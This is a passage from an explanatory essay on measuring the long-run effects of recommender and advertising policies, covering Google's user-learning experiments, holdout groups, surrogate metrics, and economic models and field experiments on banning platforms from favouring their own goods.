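In the first week, the new policy earns about 7% more than the old one. Between the fifth and sixth weeks it starts to earn less than the old one, and it eventually earns 5% less. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer would not be enough to prevent the wrong conclusion. In total revenue over 12 weeks, the early gains would still outweigh the later losses, so the new policy would appear to be ahead by about 0.5%.

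### What Google found and changed

Users learned from how relevant the advertisements were to their searches and how good the pages they linked to were. Hohnhold and colleagues did not find a statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or the number of tasks users brought to Google. They suspected that this was because Google already paid attention to quality, and noted that experiments on other sites had shown effects on overall use.

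They then built a model to predict users' learning from measures of quality available in a short test. They had very few observations, because each came from a study that usually lasted about three months. Several also came from similar changes, so they preferred simple models that people could interpret. The model worked for changes in which advertisements appear, but not for changes to the page's design, which were much harder to predict.

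With these predictions, Google could judge a short experiment by a long-run metric. In the example above, the short test shows a gain of 8% and the model predicts a 12% fall as users learn, so the metric is 1.08 × 0.88 − 1, a loss of about 5%. In 2011 Google also changed its formula for ranking advertisements to account for the long-run effect of showing each one, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click.

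Google made its largest change on smartphones, where it reduced the number of advertisements by about 50% over two years. It extended one of the reductions to another tenth of traffic each week for ten weeks, so the rollout itself allowed the cohort comparison. Users who had received the change earlier clicked more often than those who had just received it.

The effect on profit is less certain than the effect on clicks. Google estimated that long-term revenue would rise on balance, but the published accounts don't give a figure. The Gwern.net essay notes that clicks per advertisement rose by at most about 20% in the rollout, which can't make up for losing half the advertisements. It calculates that people would have needed to make up to 69% more searches per task to keep revenue constant. But this calculation applies the click rates from one launch to the whole reduction, and assumes that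 the removed advertisements earned as much as those that stayed. If the removed half had earned 15% of the revenue, the rest would have needed to earn 18% more.

Fewer advertisements are not always better for users, either. Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes an experiment by Sahni and Zhang in which an American search engine moved 17% of its most prominent advertisements to the side of the page for two months. The affected users gradually searched less, and the decrease persisted. They may have found the advertisements useful, which would fit Google's finding that people respond to quality.

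### What these designs can miss

People delete cookies and change devices, so a user on the old policy can return under a new cookie and be assigned to the long-exposed group without having had that group's exposure. If a third of the group were such newcomers, a true fall of 12% would look like 8%. Analyzing only old cookies would leave an unusual set of people. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) report examples from Microsoft in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* and warn that unstable cookies and the loss of some users can affect a long test more than the treatment does.

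Hohnhold and colleagues reply that a fault in the cookies would not explain why the quality of advertisements predicts the learning so well. They also found that larger changes had larger effects. These findings are good evidence that the learning is real, but they don't show that the experiments measured its full size.

Three months may also be too short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the music service Pandora changed its number of advertisements, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. The experiment covered 34 million listeners for 21 months, and each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening time by about 2%. About two fifths of the reduction came from people who had stopped listening by the final month. These listeners need not have learned anything about quality. *Measuring Consumer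 Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), the study of the experiment, describes advertisements as an implicit price for free music, and people can be slow to react to a price.

Learning about quality is also hard to distinguish from novelty or habit. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a Microsoft paper, describes a test on msn.com in which a button began opening the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks were high at first and then fell quickly, apparently because confused users kept clicking until they understood what had changed. Such a fall would appear as learning in Google's comparison of long-exposed and fresh groups, although users would have learned only what the button did. A user may also keep skipping the top of the page out of habit after she stops thinking the advertisements are bad.

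Google never asked users what they expected, so its evidence that beliefs caused the changes in clicking is indirect. The strongest evidence is that good advertisements lead users to click more and poor ones lead them to click less, which neither novelty nor habit obviously explains. Whether beliefs caused these changes matters little for predicting revenue.

### Newer cohort methods

The Microsoft paper estimates learning without a fresh group each day. It takes the change in the treated group since the start of the test and subtracts the change in the control group. Any firm can do this with an ordinary A/B test, but the method has a problem that Google designed its experiments to avoid. If the immediate effect varies with the season, the estimate of learning will include that variation.

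*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that people join a test on different days. The groups that joined on days 0 and 7 give a comparison of seven days' exposure with none, as do those that joined on days 1 and 8. The method averages all such comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In simulations, its 95% intervals around the learning curve were half as wide as with Google's comparison and about a third as wide as with Microsoft's.

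The researchers also count users who leave, which clicks per active user doesn't measure. In a simulated test of advertisements between streams, clicks per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week and by almost nothing in the long run. But users left sooner, so the expected total clicks over a user's remaining time fell by 0.70. The researchers built the earlier departures into the simulation, so the result shows that their method can detect such a loss but doesn't show how often one occurs.

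### Holdout groups

A *long-run holdout* withholds a change from a small share of users for months or years after everyone else has it. Since 2013, Facebook has shown no advertisements to 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis compares how much these users and others value Facebook, and finds no detectable difference in any of the four regions reported. The American estimate is imprecise, though, and its 95% interval includes the possibility that advertisements reduce the value by nearly a quarter.

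Google still keeps people in fixed groups to measure learning. For its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), it removed news results for 1% of users in eight European countries and kept the same users in the treatment and control groups through day 78.

It is hard to know what a holdout measures. Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, point out that firms often add new features to the treated group while the test runs. Even without new features, algorithms change as they collect data, and separating the data can itself create differences, as with the interference through shared training data described earlier.

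### Predicting the long run from the short run

Most firms can't wait a year for every decision, so they use *surrogates*, which are short-term measures that stand in for a long-term outcome. A *surrogate index* combines several surrogates into a prediction of that outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two usual assumptions. First, once the short-term measures are known, knowing which policy a user had must not improve the prediction of her long-term outcome. Second, the relationship between the short-term measures and the long-term outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the data used to estimate it. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) adds that a model trained on earlier users requires the new users and policies to be similar to the earlier ones.

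Learning can easily break the first assumption. Two groups may click equally often in week one, but if one keeps getting worse advertisements, it will click less in week twenty. The week-one clicks alone would not predict this difference. Google's metric works better because it also includes the quality of the advertisements, which users keep learning about.

Short tests usually show the correct direction of long-term effects. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a check of 200 Netflix A/B tests, in which predictions from 14 days of data agreed with outcomes at 63 days 95% of the time. Of the changes that looked worth launching based on the 14-day predictions, 79% still looked worthwhile at 63 days. The experts at the workshop also agreed that effects rarely change sign, but acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce.

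The exceptions matter for profit-driven recommenders, because experts reported that reversals are more common when firms change signals of content quality, push hard for revenue in games, or experiment with prices. In two cases, a firm that judged a change by its first month would have chosen the wrong policy. When Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group, content views were up about 0.4% after a month, but activity was lower after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

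### Learning about a class and learning about a neighbour

The woman looking for a plumber could conclude that advertisements for plumbers are poor, or that Google's advertisements are poor in general. Google measured learning across all advertisements together, so its results mainly concern the broader conclusion. The broader conclusion is more like a Netflix subscriber's trust in recommendations than what a viewer of *The Godfather* learns about its sequel.

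Beliefs about a class build up faster because every member provides evidence about the same average. Suppose individual advertisements vary so much that one bad experience moves a user's expectation only a tenth of the way towards the true average. By the standard rule for combining evidence, nine experiences move it halfway and 81 move it nine tenths of the way. A frequent searcher can have 81 such experiences quite quickly, but few people watch 81 films that closely resemble *The Godfather*.

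Beliefs about a class of items also tend to move in the same direction for everyone. With a single film, good and bad surprises partly cancel across viewers. But if Google lowers the quality of its advertisements, nearly everyone's experience gets worse, and the change shows up in the overall click rate without a survey of users' beliefs.

A bad advertisement for a plumber can also reduce clicks on a good one for insurance, and this loss won't appear in the plumber's own sales. With spillovers between similar films, the losses would be concentrated among those films, where an evaluator could look for them.

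We therefore can't tell from Google's results how far a viewer generalises from one film to another. A variation on the post-period design could separate the two kinds of learning. For three months, Google could show one group poor travel advertisements and leave their other advertisements unchanged, then return everyone to the same policy. If people had learned about advertisements as a class, they would click less on every kind. If they had learned only about similar advertisements, they would click less on hotel advertisements but keep clicking on insurance advertisements as before.

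## Banning a platform from favouring its own goods

A regulator can also change a recommender policy. Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a "gatekeeper" (a very large platform that other businesses depend on to reach customers) to rank its own services and products more favourably than similar ones from third parties. The gatekeeper must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. The Act defines ranking as relative prominence, so the rule covers a featured product as well as a list of search results. The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rule.

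In March 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Alphabet under this rule and began gathering information on whether Amazon favours its own brands. A year later it told Alphabet of its preliminary view that Google Search favours the company's own services, such as shopping and hotel booking. The Commission named the first six gatekeepers in 2023, and neither Netflix nor Spotify was among them. National law can go further. Peitz and Sobolev note in *Inflated Recommendations* (2026) that German law has explicitly allowed the competition authority to prohibit self-preferencing since 2021.

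Someone evaluating such a ban has to predict how consumers will respond when the recommendations change. Their response depends on how much they trusted the old recommendations and on what they learned from following them.

### Advice that consumers follow but do not gain from

*Recommenders' Originals* (Aridor and Gonçalves, 2022) models a subscription platform that recommends goods and also makes its own. In the version in Aridor's doctoral thesis, *The Social Network Mixtape* (2022), the platform and an independent producer each make one good, of either high or low quality. Each can raise the chance of high quality by investing more. Consumers know these chances, but they can learn about the goods' actual quality only from the platform's recommendation. They also know the platform's recommendation rule and allow for its bias.

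Suppose the independent good has a 60% chance of being high quality and the platform's own good has a 40% chance. The table compares the recommendations of an honest platform with those of a platform that wants as many people as possible to choose its own good.

| High-quality goods | How often | Honest platform | Biased platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24% | Either | Its own |
| Only the platform's | 16% | Its own | Its own |
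| Only the independent | 36% | The independent | Its own four times in nine |
| Neither | 24% | Either | Its own |

With honest advice, a consumer gets a high-quality good 76% of the time. With biased advice she gets one 60% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the advice and always choosing the independent good. She still follows it because when the platform recommends its own good, each of the two goods has an even chance of being high quality. If the platform were any more biased, she would stop following the advice. The platform's own good gets 80% of consumption despite being less likely to be high quality. If it were at least as likely to be high quality as the independent good, the platform would recommend it every time, and the advice would contain no information.

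In the thesis version, the platform chooses its recommendation rule after consumers have paid for their subscriptions, so it can take the whole value of the advice. If it had to commit to a rule before they subscribed, it would have a reason to make the advice useful, because people would pay more for it.

A ban on bias would immediately raise this consumer's chance of getting a high-quality good from 60% to 76%. But the ban would also change how much the producers invest. Under biased advice, the independent producer's share of consumption equals the difference between the two producers' chances of high quality, here 20%, so each percentage point it adds to its own chance raises its share by one point. Under honest advice its share would be 60%, but each added point would raise its share by only half a point, so it would have less reason to invest in quality.

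The result depends on how much the independent producer can earn elsewhere, for instance in cinemas. The next table shows the chance, calculated from the thesis's equations, that a subscriber ends up with a high-quality good once both producers have adjusted their investment. Earning potential is in the model's own units.

| Earning potential on the platform | Independent producer's potential elsewhere | Platform makes no goods | Platform makes goods, biased advice | Platform makes goods, honest advice |
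|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 85% | 96% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 80% |

In the first row, the independent producer already has good reason to invest, and competing against biased advice makes it invest more, so a ban lowers quality slightly. In the second row, the producer depends mostly on the platform, so bias discourages it from investing and a ban helps subscribers a great deal.

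The published paper concludes that a ban helps consumers if the platform's revenue potential is large enough, and can do significant harm if it isn't. The thesis also found losses when the platform was very large compared with the producer's other markets, because a platform that can shut its rival out may invest heavily to do so. The published abstract makes no such exception, which is an important difference for a regulator that targets only the largest platforms.

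### Honest advice can raise prices

In Peitz and Sobolev's model, consumers also know how biased the advice is, but the seller can change its price when the advice changes. Suppose a product costs 75 to supply. Of 100 customers, 52 are flexible and value it at 90. The other 48 are picky. The product suits 24 of them, who would value it at 110, and doesn't suit the other 24, who would value it at 30. Picky customers can't tell whether it suits them, but the platform can. Customers can also buy directly from the seller, but the inconvenience reduces the product's value to them by 10.

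The platform recommends the product to the 24 picky customers it suits and to 8 of those it doesn't. A picky customer who gets a recommendation therefore expects the product to be worth

(24 × 110 + 8 × 30) / 32 = 90,

the same as it is worth to a flexible customer. The seller charges 90 and makes 84 sales, for a total profit of 1,260. The 24 well-matched customers gain 20 each, and the 8 badly matched ones lose 60 each, so the gains and losses cancel. Again the advice leaves consumers no better off on average. It is also wasteful, since each of those 8 customers gets something worth 30 that cost 75 to supply.

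Suppose a regulator requires fully informative advice. If the price stayed at 90, the seller would make 76 sales, consumers would gain 480 in total, and the combined gain to consumers and firms would rise from 1,260 to 1,620. But if the platform and the seller are separate firms, the seller would rather charge 110 on the platform, where picky customers now know that the product suits them, and sell to flexible customers directly at 80. To prevent this, the platform would have to give up all but 152 of the profit. It earns 840 if it instead lets the seller serve flexible customers directly and takes all the profit from the picky ones. Flexible customers then buy through the less convenient channel, and the combined gain falls from 1,260 to 1,100. Consumers gain nothing either before or after the regulation.

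A single firm that owned both the platform and the product would be closer to a case of self-preferencing. With the same numbers, it would keep the price at 90, because it would earn 1,140 that way and 1,100 by splitting its customers between the two channels. The regulation would then achieve the full 1,620. Even then, the rule would backfire if slightly more customers were picky, between about 50 and 57 in every 100.

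Peitz and Sobolev show that requiring informative advice never reduces consumer surplus in their model, although it can reduce the combined gain. Whether the policy has backfired may therefore depend on whether profits are counted. They also describe a rule that would always achieve the best outcome by allowing informative advice only when the seller charges a specified price. But to set that price, a regulator would need to know the seller's costs and how much customers value the product.

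In both models, people follow biased advice as readily as honest advice, so how often they accept recommendations doesn't measure the value of a ban. The models also assume that consumers know the policy from the start. After a real ban, current subscribers could benefit immediately by continuing to follow the advice, but people who had stayed away because the advice was worthless would first have to find out that it had improved.

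### Bias that pays off later

*Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) studies a platform with no immediate reason to favour its own content. Like Netflix, it charges subscribers a fee and pays an outside studio a fixed sum, so its current earnings don't depend on which film a subscriber watches. If there were only one period, honest recommendations would be most profitable, because people pay more for a subscription that matches them with films they like.

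With two periods, the platform can gain from bias. A recommendation tells a subscriber which studio's films suit her, which affects what she will pay in the second period. When more subscribers believe the platform's own films suit them, the platform loses less if negotiations with the outside studio break down, so it can negotiate a lower fee. But the platform also wants subscribers to expect a lot from the whole catalogue. This gives it a reason to recommend whichever studio is generally better, even if it is the outside one.

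Suppose 30% of subscribers would be better off with the platform's own content and 70% with the outside studio's. If the platform has 90% of the bargaining power, the formula in the paper implies that it recommends its own content to about 12% of subscribers. The platform then favours its rival, and a ban on favouring its own content would not stop it, but with less bargaining power it would favour itself.

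Subscribers in this model can't observe the bias, but they guess it correctly, so the platform doesn't fool them on average. It would have an incentive to add bias if they expected none. The model also relies on recommendations changing what people believe about later films, but the MovieLens experiment found no detectable association between recommending a film and people's uncertainty about similar ones.

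### A constructed example with two choices

In an invented example, a platform offers two of its own goods (the A goods) and two rival goods (the B goods). A consumer initially expects each to be worth 0, with a variance of 1. Her beliefs have the Gaussian form that Aridor and colleagues assume, with a correlation of 0.5 between goods in the same group and none between groups. Biased advice leads her to try an A good, which turns out to be worth x. A ban then removes the advice, and she chooses again.

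Her expected value for the other A good is now x/2, and its variance has fallen to 3/4. The B goods are as uncertain as before. Using certainty equivalents, as in the simulation of film viewers, she chooses the other A good if

x/2 − ½γ(3/4) > −½γ, or x > −γ/4,

where γ is her aversion to uncertainty. At γ = 1 she stays with A unless the first good was worth less than −0.25 to her. If the platform's goods are as good as she initially believed, this gives the following shares.

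| What the consumer has tried | Chance that she chooses A after the ban |
|---|---|
| An A good, because of the advice | 59.9% |
| A B good | 40.1% |
| Nothing yet | 50% |

Suppose everyone chose A while the advice was in place, and the ban then reduces A's share by 40 percentage points among existing customers, who have already followed the advice, and by 50 points among new ones. If four fifths of the people in a study are existing customers, researchers will find a fall of 42 points. If they repeat the study when half of the customers are new, they will find a fall of 45 points, even though the ban is no stricter.

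The eventual fall is 50 points. New customers also learn from their first choices, but half of them start with A and half with B, so the two effects cancel out. An evaluation that used only existing customers would therefore underestimate how much the ban eventually changes the market.

The persistence comes entirely from aversion to uncertainty. Without it (γ = 0), good and bad experiences with A balance out, and consumers who followed the advice choose A half the time. At γ = 2, they choose it 69.1% of the time. If people preferred uncertain goods, as the food-delivery service's customers seemed to, those steered towards A would be less likely than newcomers to choose it again.

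Persistence isn't evidence of harm to consumers, either. If the two groups of goods are equally good, a consumer does equally well on average whether she starts with A or B. Her second choice is worth 0.193 on average in both cases, because she stays with a group after a good experience and usually leaves after a bad one. The rival does lose sales, which may matter to a competition authority.

If A goods are really worth −0.4 on average, but consumers still begin by expecting 0, more of those who try A are disappointed, and only 44.0% choose it again. Learning now works against the platform, because consumers who followed its advice are less likely than newcomers to choose its goods. This happens only if the goods are bad enough. If their true average were −0.1, 56% of the steered consumers would still choose A again.

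Most of the harm occurs at the first choice. If A goods average −0.4, a consumer steered to one loses 0.4 on that choice. Her second choice is then worth 0.021 on average, compared with 0.033 if she had started with B, so she loses another 0.012. An evaluation that measured only the immediate loss would capture 97% of the total. If the true average were −0.1, the later loss would be about the same size but would make up about a tenth of the total. Even when beliefs greatly affect market shares, they can have little effect on consumer welfare.

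This result depends on how easily the consumer can try something else. Here a B good is always available, and she considers it whether or not the platform recommends it. The later losses could be much larger if the platform hid the B goods or if disappointment led her to leave the market.

### Hiding Amazon's brands

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay found in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* that Amazon's search results place its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, above products with similar observable characteristics. In a later paper, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), they tested what happens when shoppers can't see a platform's own goods.

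In the experiment, American adults installed a browser extension the researchers had built, which randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The extension changed nothing for the control group, hid Amazon's brands from the second group, and hid an equal number of randomly chosen products from the third. The researchers included the third group to check whether any effect of hiding Amazon's brands came just from having fewer products to choose from.

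Participants first chose six products from everyday categories such as batteries and paper towels. To give them a reason to choose carefully, the researchers bought one of the six for about a third of the participants. The extension then kept hiding products for eight weeks while they all shopped as usual.

In the categories where Amazon sells its own brands, those brands made up 9% of the control group's choices and 2% of choices in the group for which the extension was meant to hide them, though it couldn't hide them everywhere. The second group chose products with similar prices and star ratings, and did not search more to find them. Amazon's share of their visits to shopping sites did not change either, and the estimate rules out a change of more than about 4 percentage points. The clearest difference was that their chosen products had fewer ratings, about 19,000 on average compared with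 nearly 28,000 in the control group.

The researchers used these choices to estimate a model of demand, then simulated removing Amazon's brands. The estimated loss of consumer surplus was 5.4%, or 17 cents per search, in the September 2025 version and 5.5% in the revised abstract. About a tenth of the loss comes from competitors raising their prices. Most comes from losing products that some people prefer, although the average participant said that an Amazon-branded product was worth slightly less to her than an otherwise identical one.

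Removing the brands goes much further than Article 6(5), which requires only equal treatment in ranking. The researchers therefore also simulated moving Amazon's brands down to the positions their characteristics would justify. This slightly reduced consumer surplus, because shoppers who like the brands had to look further down the page for them.

This result is a reason not to assume that a ban will help shoppers, but it depends on how one interprets the effect of rank. The researchers estimate that effect from cases where the extension hides some products and others move up the page. They treat a low position as a search cost, which they subtract when calculating consumer surplus. If shoppers also take a high position as a sign of quality, some of the effect is information. Demoting a product would then change what shoppers believe about it, and the estimated search cost would be too high.

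The experiment provides little evidence on whether its effects last. The extension hid Amazon's brands for all eight weeks, and the researchers do not report what people bought after the brands returned. Amazon's share of visits did not change, which suggests that shoppers did not quickly turn to other shopping sites, but the researchers say such changes may take longer than eight weeks.

The estimated preferences may still reflect earlier learning. To qualify, participants had to shop on Amazon at least two or three times a month, so they had probably seen its brands in prominent positions for years. They would correspond to the consumers in the constructed example who had already been steered. Someone who tried Amazon's batteries because they were at the top of the page, and found that they worked, now has a good reason to want them there. A shopper who joined after a ban might never develop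 that preference, and might be just as happy with another brand. Because the simulation holds preferences fixed, it can't be used to separate preferences learned from past rankings from those that would exist under any ranking.

Past rankings may also have a lasting effect through the number of ratings a product has. Farronato and colleagues point out that Amazon decides which products people see, so prominence may have increased its brands' sales and therefore the number of ratings they received. Amazon can also ask for reviews of its own products more often. These ratings would remain after a ban, and new customers would see them. If people take a large number of ratings as a sign of quality, even someone who has never bought anything from Amazon will start with different expectations of the two groups of goods, unlike the newcomers in the example, who expect the same of both.

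The researchers could test for private learning by letting the hidden brands reappear and comparing the groups again, as Google did with its post-periods. They also collected participants' orders going back to January 2022, so they could check whether people who had bought Amazon's brands before were more likely to return to them. But these brands made up only 2.5% of past purchases, so a change would be hard to detect. If 300 people in each group bought 20 products each in the following month, each group would make about 150 purchases of Amazon's brands, and the study could reliably detect only a change of about a third or more. Even this is optimistic, because purchases by the same person tend to be alike.

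### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment on the social network X gives more direct evidence that removing a recommender doesn't necessarily undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed selects posts it predicts will interest the user, including some from accounts they don't follow. The chronological feed shows recent posts from accounts the user follows.

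Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their opinions on some political questions became more conservative. Moving users in the other direction had no comparable effect. An evaluator who reversed the sign of the effect of introducing the algorithm would have poorly predicted the effect of removing it.

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so the chronological feed continued to show them those activists' posts. Part of the algorithm's influence remained in each user's list of followed accounts, and it could last even if she had forgotten why she followed them.

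This kind of persistence can occur without any change in beliefs about match value. Beliefs may have contributed, since a user who discovers that she enjoys one activist's posts might expect to enjoy similar accounts and follow them. But she might equally have followed an account on impulse and never removed it. Researchers could separate these explanations by resetting some users' follow lists to what they were before the algorithm was switched on and seeing which accounts they followed again.

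The unequal effects may also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from those who had stayed with the algorithm, and respond differently to the same posts. The experiment randomised the feed people moved to, but not the one they had used before. A cleaner test would give the algorithm to a random half of a group who had never used it, wait several months, and then put everyone on the chronological feed.

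For a self-preferencing ban, a saved shopping list, a repeat order or a default brand might be the equivalent of a list of followed accounts. A shopper who set up a monthly delivery of Amazon's paper towels on the platform's advice will keep receiving them after a ban, whatever she has learned about paper towels. A regulator could address this by asking customers to confirm such choices again, but that would not change their beliefs. If customers kept buying the platform's goods because of their beliefs, the regulator would instead need to give them a reason to try a rival's goods.
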